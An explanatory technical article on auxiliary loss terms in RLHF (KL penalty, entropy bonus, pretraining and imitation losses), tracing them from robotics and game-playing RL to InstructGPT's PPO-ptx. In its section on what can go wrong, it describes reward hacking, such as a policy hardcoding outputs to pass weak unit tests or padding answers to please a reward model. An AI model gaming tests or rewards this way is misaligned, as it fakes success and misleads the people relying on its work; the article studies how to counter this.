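# Auxiliary losses in RLHF policy updates

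## The RLHF policy update and the terms added to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the model's weights are $\theta$. RLHF adjusts the weights so that the responses people prefer become more probable.

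The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its three training stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts raised the probability of answers written by hired labelers. The labelers then ranked four to nine sampled responses per prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to earn higher scores.

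Developers often add an *auxiliary loss* to the RLHF policy update. This is a term in the training objective besides the one that maximizes reward, with its own weight and often its own data. It may be a next-token loss on ordinary pretraining text, a supervised loss on demonstrations or on the model's own earlier successes, or a bonus for varied output.

### One update, step by step

An update begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy generates a response to each, and the reward model scores each finished response with a single number.

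Next comes a deduction. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model, as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Every token the policy wrote then receives the reward

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $R_t$ is the reward model's score at the last token and zero before that; as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, the score usually arrives at the end while the penalty spreads over all the tokens. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference gave it 0.05, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.05$ that token costs 0.115 points of reward.

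The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, hence the name *KL penalty*. It is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. A response the policy has stopped writing never appears in the batch, so dropping it raises the penalty only through the extra probability on whatever replaced it. The penalty also covers only the prompts used in training, so if none of them asks for a translation, it doesn't measure how the policy translates.

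The third step turns rewards into *advantages*. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come from the prompt and the text so far. In its simplest form, the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is the reward received from token $t$ onward minus that prediction. Most implementations use a smoothed version, generalized advantage estimation, which uses the value predictions at later tokens to reduce noise. A positive advantage means the response turned out better than expected from that point, so the token should become more probable.

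Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then limits how far one batch can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

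Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses, and $\rho_t$ is the factor by which the token's probability has changed since then. The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and is already more than 1.2 times as probable as before, it contributes no gradient. If it has instead become less probable, the minimum is the unclipped term and the full correction applies. For a negative advantage, the gradient is zero once the token's probability has fallen below 0.8 times its old value, and the full correction applies if the token has become more probable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. After that, the policy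 generates new responses and the ratio starts again from 1.

Schulman and colleagues found that clipping improved performance on seven simulated robotics tasks. The score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. But clipping restrains only individual updates, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ moves along with training, so many small clipped steps can still carry the policy far from where it started. The KL penalty penalizes this total distance because it is measured from the reference, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes as usually frozen.

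Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model: it samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), changes the scorer instead, putting a program that checks the answer in place of the learned reward model, and works with either algorithm. In GRPO, response $i$ contributes

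$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\left(L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{i,t}\right), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the response, $L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for its token $t$ with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage, and $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference at that token. The response's reward is $r_i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response shares the same advantage. The policy maximizes $J_{\text{GRPO}}$, the average of $J_i$ over the group and over prompts.

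### The two terms PPO already had

Adding terms to a policy's objective is older than RLHF. The full objective in the PPO paper of Schulman and colleagues is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t(\theta) - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ (for a language model, the prompt plus the text so far), $V_\theta$ is the value prediction, $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is the target it should match, $S$ is the entropy of the policy's next choice, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights.

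The loss includes a value term because one network may output both the next action and the value prediction. The two then share weights, so any step that improves the prediction also changes the policy. If the value model has its own weights, the squared error has no gradient with respect to the policy. The robotics experiments in the PPO paper used separate networks, so $c_1$ was irrelevant there. Language-model developers had a stronger reason to separate them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a separate value network so that value updates would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. GRPO has no value network, so it needs no value term.

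That leaves the entropy term, which does affect the policy. Entropy at one step is $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$, summed over the vocabulary. It is near zero when one token takes almost all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The entropy bonus is meant to keep the policy trying alternatives. But entropy carries no information about correctness, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out, so the bonus can spread probability over bad continuations as readily as over good ones.

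### Which text each term learns from

The added terms look like a mixed bag, but their gradients have a common shape. *DeepSeekMath* set it out for several training methods, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, extend it to pretraining:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} C_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

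Each method raises or lowers the log-probability of tokens in some body of text $\mathcal{D}$ by an amount $C_t$. For pretraining and SFT, $C_t$ is 1 for every token. For training on the model's own correct answers, $C_t$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. In reinforcement learning, $C_t$ depends on the reward and can be negative, which is how a policy learns to avoid some outputs.

The choice of text is the more useful thing to sort by.

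| Added term | Text on which the gradient is computed | Coefficient, up to the term's weight |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Responses the policy has just written | $-\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| Entropy bonus | Responses the policy has just written | $-\log \pi_\theta$ |
| Pretraining loss (InstructGPT's version is called PPO-ptx) | Documents from the pretraining corpus | 1 |
| Supervised loss on demonstrations | Example answers by people or another model | 1 |
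| Supervised loss on past successes | Stored responses that scored well earlier | 1 if accepted, 0 if not |

Subtracting the KL penalty's log-ratio amounts to adding an entropy bonus and a reward for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says one of the penalty's two purposes is to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus can only change the probabilities of what the policy already writes on the prompts it is given.

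Training on outside text can preserve abilities that the reinforcement-learning prompts don't exercise. A pretraining document in French keeps up the probability of French whether or not any of those prompts call for it. However, the gradient from this text does not depend on the reward, so it does not specifically target responses that exploit flaws in the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, reports that developers using RLVR sometimes mix in a small percentage of supervised updates just to stabilize training.

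Past successes are a middle case because an earlier version of the policy wrote them, and the current version might no longer produce them. They also passed through the same scorer that drives the reinforcement learning. If that scorer accepts bad answers, some will be stored as successes, and replaying them trains the policy on the same mistakes again.

### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can add a term to the reward or directly to the loss, and the choice changes how the term affects the update. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, as in the formula for $r_t$ above. The value model then learns to predict the penalty, a large penalty on a token late in a response lowers the advantage of the tokens that led to it, and PPO's clip applies. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss, which *DeepSeekMath* justifies as keeping the advantage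 calculation simple. One training setup can use both placements, as in the PPO baseline of *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), which puts the KL penalty in the reward and the entropy bonus in the loss. Supervised losses on outside text have to go into the loss because there is no sampled response whose reward they could adjust, and PPO's clip does not limit them.

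Moving the KL penalty from one place to the other is less innocent than it looks. Wang and colleagues work through the derivative of the penalized objective and find that differentiating the log-ratio itself contributes exactly zero on average; the whole effect comes from changing which responses the policy samples. So a programmer who copies the bare log-ratio into the loss, and differentiates it on a fixed batch, gets noise with no systematic pull toward the reference. GRPO uses a different estimate,

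$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

with both probabilities taken at the sampled token. This is never negative and has the right average value. Its gradient is another matter. On fresh samples it averages to $-\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a)$, which is the gradient of a supervised loss with the reference model's next-token probabilities as the target. What goes by the name of a KL penalty in GRPO therefore behaves, to a first approximation, like imitation of the old model at the points the new one visits.

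Many recent recipes have no KL penalty in either place. Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Kimi's K2 to K3 models among those that dropped it. It also reports that in the TMax recipe for terminal-using agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set $\beta$ to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that with $\beta = 0$, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, which leaves the policy free to forget. How much it forgets in practice is disputed. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, and in which drift on the new task predicted forgetting of old ones ($R^2 = 0.96$). If these results hold generally, an auxiliary loss has less forgetting to prevent than one would expect.

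### What can go wrong

When alignment training makes a model worse at other tasks, the loss is called the *alignment tax*. After RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues' models were worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English. They also scored lower on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

*Reward exploitation*, or reward hacking, concerns the trained task itself. The score used in training is a *proxy reward*, and the quality it is supposed to measure is the *true reward*. A policy exploits the proxy when it raises the score without improving the true quality. With a learned reward model, this can produce text that scores highly but reads badly, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes. Checking answers with a program removes the errors of a learned model, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that incorrect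 solutions can still pass the check. For example, given three weak unit tests, a policy can write a function that simply returns the three expected outputs without computing them.

*Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. For example, suppose a reward model slightly favors long answers. At first, the policy's answers get longer because they are more complete, and readers like them better. Later, the policy starts padding its answers, and the score keeps rising even though readers begin to prefer an earlier version of the policy.

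Authors often use "overoptimization" more loosely. *Tulu 3* reports overoptimization in RLVR because average scores across all its evaluations usually dropped as the policy moved away from its starting point. Some of its 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 87.6% for the version chosen, but tended to do worse on other tests. The math answers had not become worse, so this is closer to an alignment tax than to a proxy diverging from its target.

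Judging an auxiliary loss requires different evidence for each kind of damage. To test whether a term preserves abilities that the training would otherwise erode, one can train with and without it and compare the translations. Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether the term removes exploitation or only its visible signs. A loss on pretraining text doesn't change the reward function, so a padded answer or a fake function still earns the same score. The added term may outweigh the incentive to produce such responses, or the policy may keep producing them wherever the scorer is weak, even though the benchmark results recover.

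## Imitation losses in earlier reinforcement learning

Years before RLHF, researchers training robots and game-playing agents added imitation losses to reinforcement learning. Most used *behavior cloning*, supervised learning on recorded actions, which for a language model is the same as SFT. They added these losses for two reasons. In some tasks, an agent exploring by trial and error almost never reaches a reward, and examples lead it to one. In others, the agent can only estimate the value of actions that resemble its recorded data, and imitation keeps it close to those actions.

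Most of these agents learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If only a few actions are possible, as on a game controller, the agent can take the one with the highest $Q$. A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, so one network, the *actor*, proposes an action and another, the *critic*, estimates its $Q$.

### Finding a reward at all

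DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), learns Atari games with the help of a few human recordings. The agent first trains on the recordings alone for 750,000 updates. It then plays the game and trains on a mixture of its own experience and the recordings, which it never discards. On the recorded steps, the loss includes the term

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

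where $a_E$ is the human's action and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss disappears only when the human's action leads all the others by at least 0.8. If its value is 5.0 and the best alternative has 4.5, the loss is 0.3.

The margin is needed because the recordings cover so few actions. $Q$ is arbitrary for actions the human never took, and ordinary Q-learning trains each value toward the highest value available at the next step, so an arbitrary high value would spread backward through the whole function. The margin pushes the values of those actions below the value of the action the human took.

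A human player provided between three and twelve recordings for each of 42 games. On 41 of them, DQfD did better during the first million steps than the same kind of agent trained without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The gap was widest in games where rewards are rare. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD scored about 4,638, imitation alone 576, and reinforcement learning alone 0.1.

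Robot hands pose the same problem with far more possible actions. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. They collected 25 demonstrations per task. Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), starts with behavior cloning and then adds a second sum to the policy gradient:

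$$g = \sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \;+ \sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_D} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; \lambda_0 \lambda_1^{k} \max_{\rho_\pi} A$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's own experience, $\rho_D$ the demonstrations, $A$ the advantage and $k$ the iteration number. Each demonstrated action gets a weight proportional to the largest advantage in the current batch, which keeps the two sums on comparable scales. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, the weight starts at a tenth of the largest advantage, and that fraction shrinks by 5% per iteration.

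The hammering task shows why the demonstrations remain useful after the initial cloning. The cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. It could benefit from the demonstrated swings only after reinforcement learning had made its grip reliable.

DAPG reached 90% success at moving the ball after the equivalent of about 6 hours of robot time. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations took 98 hours and needed a hand-designed reward for partial progress. When the only reward was for completing the task, it never learned three of the four tasks. The comparison measures the combined effect of the initial cloning and the added gradient, so it doesn't show how much the auxiliary term contributed.

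Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, separated the two. Their simulated arm had to stack blocks, with 100 demonstrations to learn from. The cloning loss for the actor $\pi$ is

$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i} \left\lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \right\rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\!\left[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the demonstrated action. The last factor, the *Q-filter*, is 1 when the critic gives the demonstrator's action a higher value than the actor's, and 0 otherwise. Without it, Nair and colleagues argue, the policy could never improve much on the demonstrations because the loss would keep pulling it back.

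| Blocks in the tower | Reinforcement learning with cloning loss | Cloning only | Reinforcement learning only | Cloning first, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | 91% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are medians of five runs for three blocks and only two runs for four blocks. Starting reinforcement learning from a cloned policy did no better than cloning alone, because the critic was still untrained and its early, inaccurate estimates destroyed the actor's pretrained weights. Keeping the imitation loss on during training prevented this.

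Another test removed the cloning loss but kept the demonstrations as training experience. The agent learned to stack three blocks about half as fast and never learned to stack four. It placed one more block and then stopped, because another move could knock over blocks already earning reward.

### Staying where the value estimates hold

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot try actions itself. This makes errors in $Q$ much more dangerous. The critic has no data on actions outside the recordings, so it will overestimate the value of some of them, and the actor learns to choose exactly those actions. An online agent would try them, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot.

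Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed how little it takes to contain this problem. They started from TD3, an existing actor-critic algorithm, and added a cloning term to the actor's objective:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\bar{Q}}\, Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) - \left\lVert a_i - \pi(s_i)\right\rVert^2\right), \qquad \lambda = \alpha/\bar{Q}$$

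Here $(s_i, a_i)$ are the $N$ recorded steps, $\bar{Q}$ is the average absolute value of $Q$ over them, and the actor learns to maximize $J$. The normalization in $\lambda$ matters because $Q$ can take any size, depending on the units of the reward, while the squared difference is at most 4 when actions are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Without the division by $\bar{Q}$, multiplying every reward by 100 would make the $Q$ term far outweigh the imitation term. The experiments used $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout, with input features rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

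TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3 over 15 datasets of simulated walking and running from the D4RL benchmark, while cloning alone scored 595.3. The best competing algorithm, Fisher-BRC, scored 974.6, but it needed a separate generative model and took over two hours to train, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC. Without the cloning term, TD3+BC's performance collapsed on nearly every dataset except some of those recorded from random behavior. That exception makes sense, since there is little point in staying close to random behavior. On one such dataset, TD3+BC scored 10.2 and Fisher-BRC scored 32.2.

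*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the method a de facto standard baseline, and the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches it as one. The textbook also points out that TD3 protects itself by training two critics and using the lower estimate. The ablation shows that this protection was not enough without imitation.

### Fading and constant weights

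Rajeswaran and colleagues let the imitation weight fade because they expected the demonstrations to be better than the policy only at first. Once the policy has caught up, further imitation biases the gradient away from the reward. The Q-filter of Nair and colleagues applies the same reasoning to each state separately. In offline learning, the reason for imitating persists because the critic has no more data on unrecorded actions at the end of training than at the beginning. TD3+BC therefore doesn't reduce the weight of its imitation term during training.

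DQfD doesn't fit this division. Its purpose was exploration, but Hester and colleagues kept the imitation weight at 1.0 throughout, and on the hardest games their agent sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on. They explain that the demonstrations become more useful as the agent reaches new screens. Nair and colleagues object that a margin loss of this kind can make it impossible to surpass the demonstrator. DQfD still beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the 42 games, so the loss did not always have that effect.

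Both ways of phasing out the imitation loss have drawbacks. *SCAPE* (2021), a work on robot control, notes that the right rate for decreasing the weight is unknown, and that the policy keeps imitating the demonstrators' flawed behavior until the weight has fallen. The Q-filter avoids a schedule, but *SCAPE* warns that its abrupt switching can make the gradients oscillate. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse than a smoothly decreasing weight in every comparison. One suspected cause was that inaccurate critic estimates early in training switched off the imitation loss too soon.

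None of these experiments was designed to test a flawed reward, but the formulas have implications for one. Fading out the imitation loss assumes that the reward is correct. As the loss's weight approaches zero, the objective becomes the reward alone, and exploiting any flaw in that reward is again the best available policy. Imitation may have led the policy to better behavior by then, but the objective no longer keeps it there. The Q-filter is riskier. If the reward overrates an action, a well-trained critic learns to overrate it too, and the filter then removes the imitation loss in exactly the situations where the policy has found the exploit.

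An imitation loss with a constant weight keeps pulling the policy toward the data, but it shrinks improvements as well as exploits. Suppose $Q$ rises at a constant slope $g$ as the action moves away from the recorded one. The TD3+BC objective is then highest at a distance of $\lambda g/2$ from the recorded action, whether the slope comes from a better way of walking or from an error in the reward.

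Distance from the data is also undefined in states the data doesn't cover. On Road Runner, agents typically discover a way to score highly that looks nothing like human play. The best human recording scored 20,200. With its imitation weight fully on, DQfD reached about 50,200, close to the 51,700 of the agent trained without demonstrations, which suggests that DQfD found the exploit too. Its margin loss applied only to the 5,574 recorded steps and had no direct effect elsewhere.

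### Human play as a guide to exploration

Two game systems used closeness to human play to steer exploration toward sensible actions.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against copies of itself. During the second stage, a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the imitation policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) quotes its developers as saying they used the penalty to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". They also trained opponents to find weaknesses in the main agent, and *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that they periodically reset these opponents to the imitation policy to keep the pool varied. AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), it reached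 this level only when training began from human demonstrations, which supports the value of the demonstrations more than that of the penalty.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tested the penalty by removing it. They trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions. They rewarded the model for each item along the way, such as logs, planks, a furnace and iron.

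Instead of an entropy bonus, Baker and colleagues added the loss $\rho\,\text{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_{pt}$ is the frozen imitation model. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, an entropy bonus would make it press buttons at random, whereas this loss makes it do what a human player might do. If the KL arguments are in the usual order, the loss averages over the frozen model's actions, so it resembles the supervised loss implicit in GRPO's KL estimate more than the penalty in PPO-based RLHF. The coefficient $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, reaching about 0.027 after the full 4,000 iterations. They decayed it because a high coefficient prevented the agent from optimizing the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills.

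With the term, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent made only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already make before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, with updates overwriting skills the agent would need later while it was still learning to chop wood. The imitation model's training data showed people smelting iron, but an agent that has no iron yet gets no reward for knowing how to smelt it.

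The explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure the lost skills directly, and each condition was a single run. The two runs also used different learning rates. The agent without the KL term didn't learn to collect logs at the standard rate, so they gave it the best of five other rates, which was about a seventh as high. The KL term apparently also kept early updates from ruining the policy while the value estimates were still poor, much as the cloning loss did in block stacking.

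### Translation and summaries

Text generation brought the combination closer to RLHF. In 2016, developers trained language models for translation and summarization by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of reference texts. But they evaluated the models with automatic metrics, which count how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference. Reinforcement learning let them train on such a metric directly.

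*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained first on likelihood alone and then on the sum

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{Mixed}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}} + \mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017$$

where $\mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}}$ is the log-likelihood of the reference translations and $\mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}$ the expected reward. The reward was a sentence-level variant of BLEU, the standard translation metric. For each source sentence, the model sampled 15 translations and subtracted their average reward, as GRPO would later do with its groups. The stated purpose of the likelihood term was to stabilize training.

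For English to French, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, scoring translations from 0 to 6, gave the model 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, against 4.82 for human translations. The sample was only 500 sentences, and the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice. But the developers also considered that BLEU might not match what readers value, and they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data. Mixing in some likelihood evidently did not ensure that a higher BLEU score meant better translations. The developers reported no run on the reward alone, so it is impossible to tell whether the likelihood term kept the translations from getting worse.

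Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did make that comparison. They rewarded summaries of news articles with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word, and the difference between their scores served as the advantage. They warned that a model can game such a metric without becoming more readable or relevant, and proposed the loss

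$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

with $\gamma$ compensating for the different sizes of the two losses. Their reasoning was that likelihood training makes the model predict each word from the ones before it, as any language model does, and that this captures readability better than counting overlaps.

On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, training on likelihood alone scored 38.30 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with reference summaries. Training on reward alone scored 41.16, and training on both scored 39.87, so adding likelihood to the reward lost almost half of the gain. But human evaluators found the summaries from combined training more readable.

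This is an early case of an auxiliary loss compensating for something the reward left out. It worked under favorable conditions, because the reference summaries belonged to the same articles on which the model earned its reward. The supervised term could therefore correct the policy's writing on exactly those inputs. ROUGE remained in the objective, so the mixture still rewarded overlap for its own sake, although the supervised term partly counteracted this.

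### What carries over to RLHF

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) directly links these earlier methods to RLHF. It combined learned rewards with demonstrations and trained its agents with DQfD, including the margin loss. More generally, RLHF adopted the earlier practice of adding a supervised gradient to a reward-seeking one, so it also has to balance two quantities that have no common unit.

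The argument for a constant weight applies less directly to RLHF. An RLHF policy is trained on fresh responses, so if the value model overestimates the value of some phrase, the next batch corrects it. In that respect, RLHF is safer than offline learning. But the reward model is usually trained beforehand on a fixed set of human comparisons, and sampling more responses shows how the reward model scores them, not how people would. The unreliable estimates are now in the reward rather than the critic, and exploration can't correct them. TD3+BC's argument for staying near the data therefore still applies, but the data are now the responses people compared. A Q-filter built on such a reward model would be a poor idea, because it would drop the human example whenever the policy had found a response the model overrates.

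When a program checks a language model's answers, training can run into the same difficulty as with the robot hand that never hits the nail. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. Developers again turn to demonstrations or to the model's earlier successes.

These earlier experiments offer less guidance on the alignment tax. Each robot had one task, and nobody checked what else it could still do afterward. Even in Minecraft, the skills worth protecting were steps toward the trained goal. PPO-ptx, by contrast, was meant to preserve skills such as translation, which RLHF eroded in InstructGPT and which did not lead to a higher reward.

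## Pretraining gradients in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that performance on translation and reading comprehension fell in their first PPO experiments. They responded by adding GPT-3's original training objective to the reinforcement-learning updates, so that each step raises both the reward on customer prompts and the probability of text from GPT-3's training data. They called these models PPO-ptx and those trained without the pretraining text PPO. "InstructGPT" in their paper means PPO-ptx unless they state otherwise.

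OpenAI was also thinking about adoption, since people are less likely to use an alignment method that makes a model worse at tasks they care about, as *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains.

### The combined objective

In the notation used so far, PPO-ptx maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{prompts}},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

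where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ is the weight of the added term. The first expectation is the usual RLHF objective with its KL penalty. The second is the quantity GPT-3's original training maximized, the log-probability of text that people wrote. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives plain PPO.

Suppose a passage contains "Paris is the capital of France", and reinforcement learning has lowered the policy's probability for "France" from 0.6 to 0.3. The loss on that token has risen from 0.51 to 1.20, and the gradient of the second term pushes the probability back up. Because the target is the text itself rather than GPT-3's prediction, the policy can end up predicting the passage better than GPT-3 did.

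### A training run in numbers

InstructGPT uses pretraining text even before reinforcement learning starts. The initial policy is GPT-3 fine-tuned for two passes on the labelers' demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues tried one and two passes with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings, though they said the final policy did not seem very sensitive to the choice. Plain PPO starts from the same kind of model, so it has also been trained on a little pretraining text. A frozen copy of the initial policy is the reference for the KL penalty.

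In each iteration, the policy answers 512 prompts, sampling at temperature 1 (from its unaltered probabilities). A 6-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers. The training code subtracts the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$, and uses a 6-billion-parameter value model to compute the advantages. It then splits the 512 answers at random into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient, with the clip at 0.2, and then the gradient of the next-token loss on 512 passages of pretraining text, eight for every answer. It multiplies the second gradient by $\gamma = 27.8$, adds both gradients into the same buffer, and then updates the weights. After eight updates, the policy writes new answers.

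A full run has about 256,000 answers, or *episodes*, so the policy answers each of its 31,000 prompts about eight times. The run consists of 500 iterations, with 4,000 weight updates in total, and uses roughly 2 million passages of pretraining text. The learning rate rises from a tenth of its peak over the first ten iterations and then stays constant. The training code also keeps a moving average of the weights with a decay of 0.992.

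Adding the gradients before taking a step has a practical advantage over alternating between the two losses. If a change would raise the reward but worsen the prediction of ordinary text, the two gradients partly cancel in the buffer before the weights are updated.

The extra text doubled the training time, but the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model still took only 60 petaflop/s-days (days of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. If every passage filled the model's context window of about 2,000 tokens, the added text came to about 4 billion tokens. OpenAI describes the added text as a small fraction of GPT-3's training data.

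### Why 27.8 is not a portable number

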